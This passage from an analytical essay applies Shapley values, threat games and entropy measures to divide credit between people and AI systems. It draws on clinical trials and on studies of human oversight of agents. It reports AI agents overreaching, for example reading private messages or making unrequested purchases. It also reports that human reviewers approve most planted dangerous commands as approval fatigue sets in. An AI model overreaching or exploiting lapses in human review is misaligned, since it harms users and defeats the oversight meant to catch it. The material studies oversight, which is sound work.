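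A rule that divides credit by causal order can violate symmetry, the requirement that equal contributors get equal credit. Heskes and colleagues give an example in their study of how to divide credit among the inputs to a prediction model. A model outputs 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is one half, so when it outputs 1 there is one half to divide, and the Shapley value gives each switch a quarter. Now suppose one switch comes earlier in the causal order but has no influence on the other. The model and the data are the same, but a rule that follows the order gives the earlier switch nothing and the later one the whole half. Similarly, a doctor and an AI might each write an essential half of a treatment plan without seeing the other's work. If the AI finished a minute earlier, a rule based on the order of completion would give the doctor all the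 credit.

Machine-learning researchers have faced the same choice. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets an analyst count only orders that run from causes to effects, or only the reverse. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) illustrates the appeal of putting causes first: if one of two identical inputs causes the other, one might want to give the cause all of the credit instead of half. The equivalent here is a doctor who only copies the AI's answer. This doctor would achieve nothing alone and, like the rubber stamp under automatic execution, already gets nothing from the ordinary Shapley value. If the worths correctly describe what each party would do without the other, they already contain this causal information. Heskes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prediction models.

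Another of their examples, on bicycle rentals, suggests a more useful way to take the order into account. The season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent bicycles. When the season comes first, it gets credit for the rentals expected at its usual temperature, and the temperature gets credit only for the change in rentals when it is unusual for the season. Applied to the doctor, this means comparing the doctor's choice with that of a typical colleague who sees the same menu. In the earlier figures for this comparison, a typical doctor reaches 8 points with the AI and 4 with the older software. When the AI comes first, it gets the 4-point difference, and this doctor gets 2 points for choosing better than a colleague would. If any doctor would have recognised the one good plan among the twenty, the AI gets all the credit, whereas the precedence value gives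 it all to the doctor when the doctor's place is left empty.

Finally, Algaba and van den Brink object that, under the precedence value, players who contribute nothing can change the shares of those who do. Suppose a doctor and an AI are both necessary, so that in each order the credit goes to whichever of them joins later. If they can join in either order, each gets half. Then the hospital appoints a supervisor for the AI, who adds nothing and must join after it. Three orders are now possible, and the doctor joins after the AI in two of them, so the doctor's share rises to two thirds and the AI's falls to one third. A long chain of such supervisors would push the AI's share towards zero. Algaba and van den Brink describe a revised rule that removes irrelevant players before counting the orders.

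For one person and one AI, the AI-first order gives the person their leave-one-out contribution and the AI the rest. Dividing the whole outcome this way makes credit for the joint effect depend on the timetable, which the hospital can change.

### Filling in the worths from trials

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested an arrangement close to a menu. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini proposed its two most likely answers to a question and briefly explained each, and then members of the public, not experts, gave their own answers. The questions covered factual knowledge, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. Participants saw these menus only for the questions on which the AI was least confident, and the results come from 122 of those questions.

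*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors each diagnosed up to six cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and suggested next steps. The doctors submitted possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps, and specialists scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The doctors could write their own answers and discuss the case with the AI, so they had more freedom than someone choosing from a fixed list. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other wrote down their answers before seeing it.

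*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, with a disappointing result. In that trial, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring scheme in their later trial but designed their system to compare its own assessment with the doctor's.

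The shares in the table are illustrative calculations based on these results, not figures from the trials. They assume the automatic-execution baseline, so v(A) is the score of the AI's own top-ranked answers, and v(none) is 0 because a blank answer scores nothing. The person's number again comes first.

| | v(H) | v(A) | v(AH) | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the 2024 trial | 74 | 90 | 76 | 30 and 46 | −14 and 2 |
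| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 90 | 85 | 35 and 50 | −5 and 10 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75 | 90 | 82 | 33.5 and 48.5 | −8 and 7 |
| Xu and colleagues, individuals | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 14.5 and 23.8 | 0.6 and 9.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, majority vote | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 18.0 and 20.5 | 0.8 and 3.3 |

All three rows for doctors fit the pattern of the person lowering the result, though in the trial by Everett and colleagues the gap between the AI alone and either group was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, but its results section gives 87%. Using 87%, the shares in the AI-first group would be 36.5 for the doctors and 48.5 for the AI, and the doctors' leave-one-out contribution would be −2. The doctors' Shapley shares look large mainly because v(none) is 0. If someone who knew nothing about medicine could score 20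 by guessing, each party's share would be 10 points lower.

This trial also shows how much credit can depend on the order of moves. In the AI-first group, the precedence value gives the AI 90 points and the doctors −5. In the group where the doctors answered first, the same principle gives the doctors 75 points and the AI 7. The doctors' credit differs by 80 points between the groups, although the groups' overall scores differed by only 3, which was not a significant difference. The order did affect part of the work, since the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. It may also have affected the AI. When the doctors went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis appeared from the transcripts to draw on what they had written, so the score the AI got working alone may not be the right v(A) for that group.

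In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the person's leave-one-out contribution was slightly positive. Researchers call this complementarity. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as a team doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which means both leave-one-out contributions are positive. Ferrario and colleagues warn that this is a low bar in some respects. Two poor performers can meet it by being slightly less poor together, and the definition doesn't count the time and effort spent on a small gain.

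Complementarity doesn't require a positive joint effect either. For individuals in this experiment, the joint effect was 38.3 − 37.7 − 28.4 + 0 = −27.8. The researchers also calculated that someone who always picked the better of the AI's answer and an unaided person's answer would be right 49.7% of the time. So 16.4 points of the negative joint effect come from questions that both would have answered correctly. The other 11.4 points are the gap between this ideal chooser's accuracy and that of the people who saw the menus.

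The people had trouble with the questions a human selector is there for, the ones the AI had got wrong. Seeing the two answers raised their accuracy on these by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, compared with 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. They tended to choose the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct. Combining several people's answers into a majority vote raised the human share from 14.5 to 18.0, but with majority voting none of the differences between people, AI and team were statistically significant.

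Radiologists had the same difficulty with a longer menu. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave some of their 101 participants a ranked list of five diagnoses from GPT-4. The correct diagnosis came first in 65% of cases and was somewhere on the list in 80%. Radiologists who saw the list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that was not significant. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the AI's explanation was sound. Those who saw only a single diagnosis followed a wrong one in 25% to 31% of cases. A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy most, by 12.2 points. A longer menu therefore doesn't guarantee a larger contribution from the person who chooses.

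People did better in an experiment where they had to stay within the menu. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out a forest fire one tile at a time. An AI scored every burning tile, and players could pick only from those whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied how close, from a setting where the AI made every decision to one where players could choose any burning tile. Players did best at a setting in between, where they outperformed people alone by 29.65% and the AI alone by 2.31%.

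If these percentages are reductions in the number of tiles that caught fire, then for every 100 tiles lost by people alone, the AI lost about 72 and people with the menu about 70. The person's leave-one-out contribution is then 1.7 tiles and the AI's is 29.7. The Shapley shares also depend on how much would burn if nobody fought the fire, but the AI's share is always 28 tiles larger because the difference depends only on v(A) and v(H). The design helps explain why the players didn't lower the result. The AI alone and the person alone are both possible settings, so the best setting should on average be at least as good as either. However, the researchers chose it from dozens of settings, so some of its small advantage over the AI may be luck, and the method hasn't yet been shown to work outside a simple game.

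Across the wider literature, the person more often lowers the result when the AI is stronger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 review, combined 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than the person alone where the person was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams tended to lose in decision tasks and gain in creative ones, and that the overall loss disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

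Newer evidence suggests that the last result was not an early sign of improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their own review with experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in these the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 worse without the outlying experiments. Results varied widely between studies. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that this correlation may have other causes.

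These averages can't be converted into Shapley shares, because the two comparisons come from different sets of studies and standard deviations don't measure value on a common scale. They do suggest how the shares will shift as AI improves. If people override a better AI as often as before and v(AH) rises by less than v(A), the person's share falls by half the difference between the two increases.

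## Who gets the credit when the person stops a disaster?

Sometimes a person helps most by rejecting everything the AI proposes. Suppose an AI system that maintains a hospital's computers proposes deleting a database of patient records. The deletion would lose 1,000 points, but the person reviewing the proposal rejects it, so the outcome is 0. Without the AI, the outcome would also have been 0, whether or not the person was there. Under the automatic-execution baseline, the AI alone would have deleted the records, so v(A) = −1,000. Under the approval baseline, v(A) = 0. The table gives the shares for this case.

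| Rule and baseline | AI | Person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, automatic execution | −500 | +500 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, automatic execution | 0 | +1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precedence value with the AI first, automatic execution | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Shapley value, approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, if the AI joins first, it contributes −1,000, and the person then contributes +1,000 by preventing the damage. If the person joins first, neither changes anything, because the person is already there to reject the AI's proposal. Averaging over the two orders gives the AI −500 and the person +500. These sum to zero because the hospital ends up where it would have been without either of them.

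The AI's leave-one-out contribution is zero only because a reviewer was there to catch the error, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the AI is. The precedence value assigns the whole danger to the AI and credits the person with removing it, which is probably how most people would describe what happened.

Under the approval baseline, nothing could happen without the person's consent, so there was never a danger to avert. All four coalitions are therefore worth 0, both players are null players, and the veto earns no credit.

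The veto's value reappears if we compare the person's share with what they would have got for approving the deletion. Under the approval baseline, v(AH) would then have been −1,000 and each player's share −500. Under automatic execution, the person would have got 0 and the AI −1,000, because the deletion would have gone ahead anyway. The veto therefore improves the person's share by 500 under both baselines, from −500 to 0 (blame avoided) under the approval baseline and from 0 to 500 (credit earned) under automatic execution. Automatic execution looks too lenient here, since someone who approves a disaster gets no blame.

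Both baselines correspond to real designs. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that automation researchers distinguish systems that only suggest an action from systems that act unless a person vetoes it. But the formal design doesn't always show what would happen without a reviewer. Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks by running commands itself, asked for permission by default for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. For those users, the alternative to reviewing the agent's actions is to let them all go ahead, so automatic execution is the more realistic baseline.

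### Disasters from outside

Now suppose the danger comes from somewhere else. Attackers are about to delete the records, the AI lists twenty possible countermeasures, and the person recognises the only one that works. Neither could have stopped the attack alone, so every worth is −1,000 except v(AH), which is 0. There are now 1,000 points to divide, and the Shapley value gives each player 500.

The person's share is unchanged, but the AI's has gone from −500 to +500. An incident log might record both cases as a threat to the records that ended without damage. To assess the AI, the hospital also needs to know whether the threat would have existed without it.

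A single menu can contain both a harmful option and a useful one. If the AI's first choice is worth −1,000 and its second is worth 10, and the person picks the second, then v(A) = −1,000 and v(AH) = 10. The AI's share is −495 and the person's is 505. If the AI had ranked the two options in the opposite order, its share would have been 10 and the person's 0. The ranking matters this much because, under the automatic-execution baseline, the hospital carries out the AI's first choice.

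### The bus driver and Superman

The same four worths apply to a joke from the online discussion of Sempere's *Shapley values*. A bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and gets the passengers to their destination early. The participants found it silly to give the driver half the credit, but accepted that the Shapley value does.

It does so only on one reading of the case. Let D be the cost of the crash and e the value of arriving early. With neither of them, nothing happens, which is worth 0. Superman alone is also worth 0, because there is no bus to catch. The driver alone is worth −D and the two together are worth e. The shares are then

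driver's share = ½ (−D − 0) + ½ (e − 0) = (e − D) / 2

Superman's share = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (e + D) = (e + D) / 2

If the crash is worth −1,000 and the early arrival is worth 10, the driver gets −495, like the AI with the dangerous first choice. He gets half the credit, e/2, only if his own worth leaves out the crash.

One reply in the discussion describes a case where leaving it out makes sense. Suppose the driver drove off the cliff only because he knew Superman was free. Without Superman he would have stayed on the road, so he is worth 0 alone and earns half the value of the early arrival. A system designed to propose risky actions only when a reviewer is on duty would be in the same position, provided it works as designed. The reply also points out that the driver may have distracted Superman from saving a different bus. If that rescue was worth B, Superman alone is worth B, and the driver's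 share falls by a further B/2. For the hospital, B would be the value of whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time.

The participants also considered excluding some players, such as a driver whose aims are unrelated to the passengers' welfare. An excluded player is treated as part of the circumstances, like the weather. If we exclude the AI from the hospital's case, the person faces a loss of 1,000, prevents it and gets all 1,000 points, the same as the leave-one-out contribution. This is reasonable if the hospital only wants to compare its reviewers. But nobody is blamed for the danger, and it isn't clear that an AI that made a mistake in a task the hospital gave it has different aims from the hospital's.

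A more general objection in the same discussion is that the Shapley value can reward luck. Someone who funds a project that is almost certain to fail has made a bad decision, even if a stranger happens to rescue it. The Shapley value of the actual event still gives the funder a share of the success. The suggested remedy is to use expected values instead.

### From one veto to a policy

Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals are worth 10 points each, and one costs 1,000. Nothing happens without a proposal, so v(none) = v(H) = 0. If the hospital carried out every proposal, the average result would be

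v(A) = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1

A person with a perfect veto rejects only the harmful proposal, so v(AH) = 9.9. The person's Shapley share per decision is ½ × (9.9 + 0.1) = 5.0, and the AI's is ½ × (−0.1) + ½ × 9.9 = 4.9.

The AI's share was −500 points for the single event, but it has almost half the credit over all hundred cases. The two results are consistent because the Shapley value is additive, so each share of the total is the sum of the shares in the individual cases. In each good case, the proposal would have gone ahead without the person, so the AI gets all 10 points. In the bad case, the AI gets −500 and the person gets +500. The totals are 490 for the AI and 500 for the person. A hospital will therefore undervalue the AI if it calculates shares only for its near misses, and undervalue the person if it calculates them only for its successes.

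Under the approval baseline, each player gets 4.95 per decision. The person now earns 5 points for each of the 99 approvals and nothing for the veto, although spotting the one bad proposal is the only part that takes skill. That skill is visible only when we compare the person with someone who approves every proposal, who would get −0.05 per decision under this baseline. The difference is 5.0, the same as under automatic execution.

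Judging the policy instead of the event also avoids giving too much credit for lucky vetoes. Suppose a reviewer who can't tell the proposals apart rejects one on a whim, and it happens to be the harmful one. The reviewer earns 500 points if credit is based on the event. But a proposal picked at random has an expected value of −0.1, so rejecting it gains 0.1 on average, and the reviewer's share is 0.05.

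The person's share also depends heavily on how often the AI's proposals are harmful. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, a person with a perfect veto would get 0.5 points per decision instead of 5.0, and the AI's share would rise to 9.49. The person would get a tenth of the credit for equally good reviewing, so anyone paid according to their share would have a reason to prefer a more dangerous AI.

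Real reviewers miss some harmful proposals and reject some good ones. Let d be the detection rate, the proportion of harmful proposals that the person rejects, and f the false-rejection rate, the proportion of good proposals that the person rejects. If a rejected proposal is worth 0, then

v(AH) = 9.9 × (1 − f) − 10 × (1 − d)

Subtracting v(A) = −0.1 leaves 10d − 9.9f. Each harmful proposal caught saves 1,000 points but only one in 100 is harmful, which gives the 10, and the 9.9 comes from the good proposals in the same way. Half of the difference is the person's share:

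person's share = (10d − 9.9f) / 2

The AI's share is always 0.1 lower than the person's. A person who approves everything gets 0, and one who rejects everything gets 0.05. The person earns substantial credit only by rejecting harmful proposals at a clearly higher rate than good ones.

False rejections matter more when disasters are rarer. If one proposal in 10,000 loses 1,000 points and the rest are worth 10, a person who catches every harmful proposal but rejects 3% of the good ones has a share of about −0.1. The formula penalizes false rejections heavily because it treats each one as a complete loss. The loss is smaller if the AI can make another proposal.

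### How many harmful actions do people catch?

Anthropic ran the largest published test of d for AI agents. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which Claude Code asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

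The result warrants caution because the testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a change it was making, from asking users about each action to letting an automated check decide. But the decline over the session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

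In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of its plans, so they are quite willing to say no when the agent shows them a whole approach instead of a single command. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't by itself show whether people review them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should allow for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue rather than preference.

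*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. Participants with no background in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so d = 0.596 and f = 0.059.

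These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 decisions to make and more than a third of the actions overreached. The overreach was also mild, and some of it may have been welcome. Only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% blocked a public post about the user's trip. Whether people block such actions therefore depends partly on taste, so 59.6% is an imperfect estimate of the share of real disasters they would catch.

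The next table puts these rates into the formula. The shares are illustrative and are still based on the assumption that one proposal in 100 is a disaster. Anthropic didn't report how often its testers rejected harmless commands, so the 3% rejection rate in the testers' rows comes from ordinary use.

| Reviewer | d | f | Person's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect veto | 100% | 0% | 5.00 | 4.90 |
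| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 2.69 | 2.59 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 3% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | −0.10 |

A tired reviewer is already close to one who approves everything. The AI loses credit along with the person, although its proposals are the same in every row.

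Yan also tested whether people do better if they decide in advance. Another 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something: always allow it, never allow it, or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. Still, their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 actions. A "never" rule is a veto cast in advance, and the person gets the credit for what it blocks, even if they are asleep at the time, because the rule wouldn't exist without them.

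Detection rates can be low for reasons other than fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read through a detailed list of the steps taken by an agent operating a computer also missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. A hospital therefore can't estimate d by asking its reviewers how sure they are. It would have to plant harmful proposals, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers reject.

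### If a later safeguard would have caught it

Suppose the person rejects the deletion, but the hospital also has an automated check that would have blocked it a second later. Philosophers who study causation call this preemptive prevention, and they disagree about whether the person prevented anything.

Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* recounts an example that McDermott published in 1995. A fielder catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a wall with a window behind it. Most people first say that the catch did not save the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball. McDermott found that he could change their minds by arguing that the fielder and the wall between them kept the ball from the window, and the ball never reached the wall, so it must have been the fielder. Hitchcock replies that there is no reason to trust the second reaction more than the first. In his view,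 everyone agrees about what would have happened in each case, and there is no further fact about who prevented the damage.

In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins replaced the wall with a second fielder who is ready to catch the ball if the first one misses. According to Collins, Hall and Paul in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, common sense now credits the first fielder with saving the window, even though the window would have been just as safe without the catch. Collins suggests that our judgement depends on how far-fetched it would be for the backup to fail, and it is far more far-fetched for a ball to pass through a brick wall than for a fielder to drop it.

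In other cases too, an action can be a cause even when a backup would have produced the same result. In an example from Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw plainly caused the bottle to break, though it would have broken anyway. The philosopher David Lewis explained this by a chain of events from the throw to the breakage, each of which depends on the one before. His explanation is harder to apply to the fielders, because the second one is ready to catch the ball at every step.

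To divide credit, we can quantify Collins's suggestion with the probability p that the safeguard would have failed, although he does not equate far-fetched with improbable. Then v(A) = −1,000p, the veto's leave-one-out contribution is 1,000p, and the person's Shapley share is 500p. If the safeguard is like a brick wall, p is close to 0 and the veto gets almost no credit. If it fails half the time, the person's share is 250.

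Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of p, because the company ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 and missed the other 11%. It missed only 6 of the 143 that testers rejected, because the commands that people notice are also easier for the check. For a command that a person caught, p is therefore about 4.2%, so the veto of a 1,000-point disaster has a leave-one-out contribution of 42 and a Shapley share of 21.

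On the same figures, the check also changes the value of the testers' whole policy. Without the check, the testers prevent 13.6% of disasters. With it, they prevent an extra 0.6%, which is worth 0.06 points per decision if one proposal in 100 would cause a disaster. If they also reject 3% of the good proposals that the check would have let through, they lose 0.30 points, so their leave-one-out contribution is negative. A reviewer who noticed different problems from the check could still be valuable.

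The analysis so far treats the check as part of the hospital's equipment, which stays in place when the person is absent. The check can also be treated as a third player. If the person and the check would each have stopped the deletion, both have a leave-one-out contribution of 0, and the Shapley shares are −333 for the AI and +167 each for the person and the check. Treating the check as equipment fits a hospital that will keep it whatever happens and is deciding how much human review to pay for. If the hospital has yet to decide on both the check and human review, treating the check as a player fits better.

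### The power to do harm

In game theory, the power to cause a disaster can also count in a player's favour. Suppose the company that runs the AI can deliberately let the deletion go ahead. The company would lose nothing, the hospital would lose 1,000 points, and the two can pay each other to reach an agreement. Each side now has its own payoff, whereas the earlier calculations used one payoff for the pair.

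Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of Threats*, study situations like this. They give every coalition a threat power, t(S). In a conflict between two sides, this is the largest lead in total payoff that one side can guarantee itself over the other. One side's lead is the other's deficit, so the threat power of a coalition is always minus that of everyone outside it. A player's value is an average of the threat powers of the coalitions that include the player. For two players, the formula is

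value of player 1 = ½ t(both) + ½ t(player 1)

where t(both) is the most they can achieve together. The company and the hospital can achieve 0 together, by leaving the records alone. If they fall out, the company stays at 0 and the hospital drops to −1,000, so the company's threat power is 1,000. Its value is +500 and the hospital's is −500.

These are the Shapley shares from the first table with the signs reversed. The two formulas are nearly the same, since with v(none) = 0 the AI's Shapley share is ½ v(AH) + ½ [v(A) − v(H)]. They differ in what happens when the players don't cooperate. In the Shapley calculation, the person is absent and the damage counts against the AI that caused it, whereas in a game of threats, each side acts against the other and the hospital's loss strengthens the company's position. The 500 points are what the hospital might give the company to avoid being harmed.

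A threat is worth less if carrying it out also hurts whoever makes it. If the company would also lose 400 points in lawsuits over the deletion, its lead shrinks to 600 and its value to 300. If it would lose 1,000 or more, the threat is worth nothing. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains that Shapley's original method for such conflicts ignores this loss. The method gives each coalition the payoff it can guarantee for itself, which is 0 for the company and −1,000 for the hospital however large the lawsuits are, so the company's value would stay at 500. In one of the paper's examples, two players who each pursue their own interest end up with 1 and 5. The first player can also wreck the arrangement and leave both with 0, which raises that player's value to 3. If the first player can lose a point by wrecking it, the value falls to 2.5.

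The right to withhold approval is a threat of the same kind. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official who can approve or refuse any number of private projects and gains nothing from them directly. They find that the official's position is worth half the profit of every project, which they interpret as a measure of how much the official could collect in bribes. The approval baseline gives the same half to a person who approves everything.

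The 2017 working paper of the same name extends the analysis to a regulator who must approve or block a large number of projects together. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of the total output. If the expected punishment for blocking the projects without a good reason is a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment of half the lost output cuts the regulator's share from about a quarter to about a sixteenth.

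Numbers like these can help a hospital work out how exposed it is to the company, or how large a contractual penalty would make a threat worthless. They measure bargaining strength. Using them to measure merit would be perverse, because the company's value would double if the AI could do 2,000 points of damage instead of 1,000.

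## Why can a choice of very few bits earn a large share?

In the perfect veto example, the reviewer approved 99 proposals, rejected one and earned slightly more than half of the value. The reviewer only answered yes or no, and the AI settled every other detail of what the hospital did. One could object that a person who determines so little of the output can't have earned half the credit for it.

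The Shapley value and the leave-one-out contribution are based on how much each participant changes the value of the outcome. The objection instead relies on a measure of information, which is how much of the output each participant determined, regardless of its value.

### Bits of selection

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of four equally likely options takes two bits, because two such questions identify the option: whether it is in the first half of the menu, and whether it comes first in that half. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so choosing from a menu of 1,024 takes only 10. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which is about picking the best of several training runs of a language model, proves that a choice among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. It also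 points out that a few bits of selection can accompany a large difference in score.

A predictable choice carries less information. If an option has probability p, learning that the person chose it gives log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over all the options is the entropy of the choice, written H. If someone takes the AI's first suggestion 70% of the time and each of three others 10% of the time, the choice has an entropy of 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. If they always take the first suggestion, the entropy is zero.

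Now suppose an AI picks among 1,024 equally likely actions and a person rejects one in a hundred, for reasons that the AI's data do not reveal. The AI's pick carries 10 bits. The veto carries

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits

The output is either one of the 1,024 actions or nothing, with an entropy of 9.98 bits, of which the veto supplies about 0.8%. The perfect veto, which also rejected one proposal in a hundred, earned about 51% of the value.

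The two percentages don't conflict, because entropy depends only on probabilities, not on what is at stake. If the disaster meant losing 1,000,000 points instead of 1,000, the person's share would rise from 5 points per decision to 5,000, but the veto would still carry 0.08 bits.

### Responsibility as a share of entropy

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this way of counting into a measure of human responsibility:

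responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the output, and Y stands for all the automation's variables: the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains in the output once Y is known. The person's responsibility ranges from 0, when the automation's variables fully determine the output, to 1, when they have no bearing on it. For the veto above, the person's responsibility is 0.08 / 9.98, the same 0.8%.

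Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified autonomous weapon. The system classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target, and a person with some information of their own decides whether to fire. If the person makes the best possible use of both sources, their responsibility falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as they are at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person can make the final decision and contribute almost nothing to it.

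In their model, the same information flows whether the weapon fires only with the person's approval or fires unless the person objects. The choice between the approval and automatic-execution baselines therefore doesn't affect this measure, though it can move half of the Shapley credit.

But the formula has its own oddities, because a reviewer gets credit for whatever the AI's variables can't predict. Suppose a reviewer rejects one proposal in a hundred at random, without reading any. That reviewer's responsibility is 0.8%, although the rejections are worth practically nothing. Another reviewer always rejects the same ten of the 1,024 actions, all of them disastrous. Anyone who knows what the AI proposed can predict the output, so this reviewer's responsibility is 0, even though the veto is as valuable as before.

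Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. An automated classifier helped them by showing a red or green light. The researchers made the task easier for some students than for others, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate classifier.

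| Student | Classifier | Responsibility with the best use of information | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except where a less accurate student worked with an accurate classifier. These students trusted their own judgement too much, and a second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same figure, 43%. Students in this pairing would have done better by following the light every time, so their leave-one-out contribution under automatic execution was negative. Yet their measured responsibility was almost four times what the best use of the information would have produced. An entropy can't be negative, so this measure can't distinguish useful from harmful influence. That is acceptable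 if responsibility is meant to include blame, but it means the measure can't be used to assign credit.

The entropy formula also needs many repeated decisions, which is a problem for an inquiry into one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events. One compares the person's final beliefs with what they would have believed from the system's information alone and from their own information alone. The other measures how reasonable the action was by dividing e^U for the chosen action by e^U for the best available one, where U is the expected payoff.

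In Douer and Meyer's example, a system raises an alarm, but the person has strong evidence that nothing is wrong and ignores it. An ideal reasoner with both pieces of evidence would put the chance of a real problem at 8%. The alarm turns out to be right, and the person's decision loses 20 points. The first measure attributes 79% of the information behind the decision to the person. The second gives the decision a perfect score of 1, because ignoring the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. So Douer and Meyer had to include payoffs again to judge a single decision. The second measure is a ratio that also depends on the unit of measurement. Acting on the alarm scores almost 0, but it would score 0.85 if the payoffs were expressed in units a hundred times larger.

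### Information in a text

When the output is a text, a language model can estimate how probable each word was. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, used this to measure how much of an AI-written text comes from the person's prompt. With x for the prompt and y for the text,

human contribution = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

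I(y) is the text's self-information, which measures how improbable the text is under the model without the prompt, and I(y | x) measures how improbable it remains with the prompt. The difference is the mutual information between the prompt and the text. If a text carries 100 bits without the prompt and 40 with it, the person contributed 60%.

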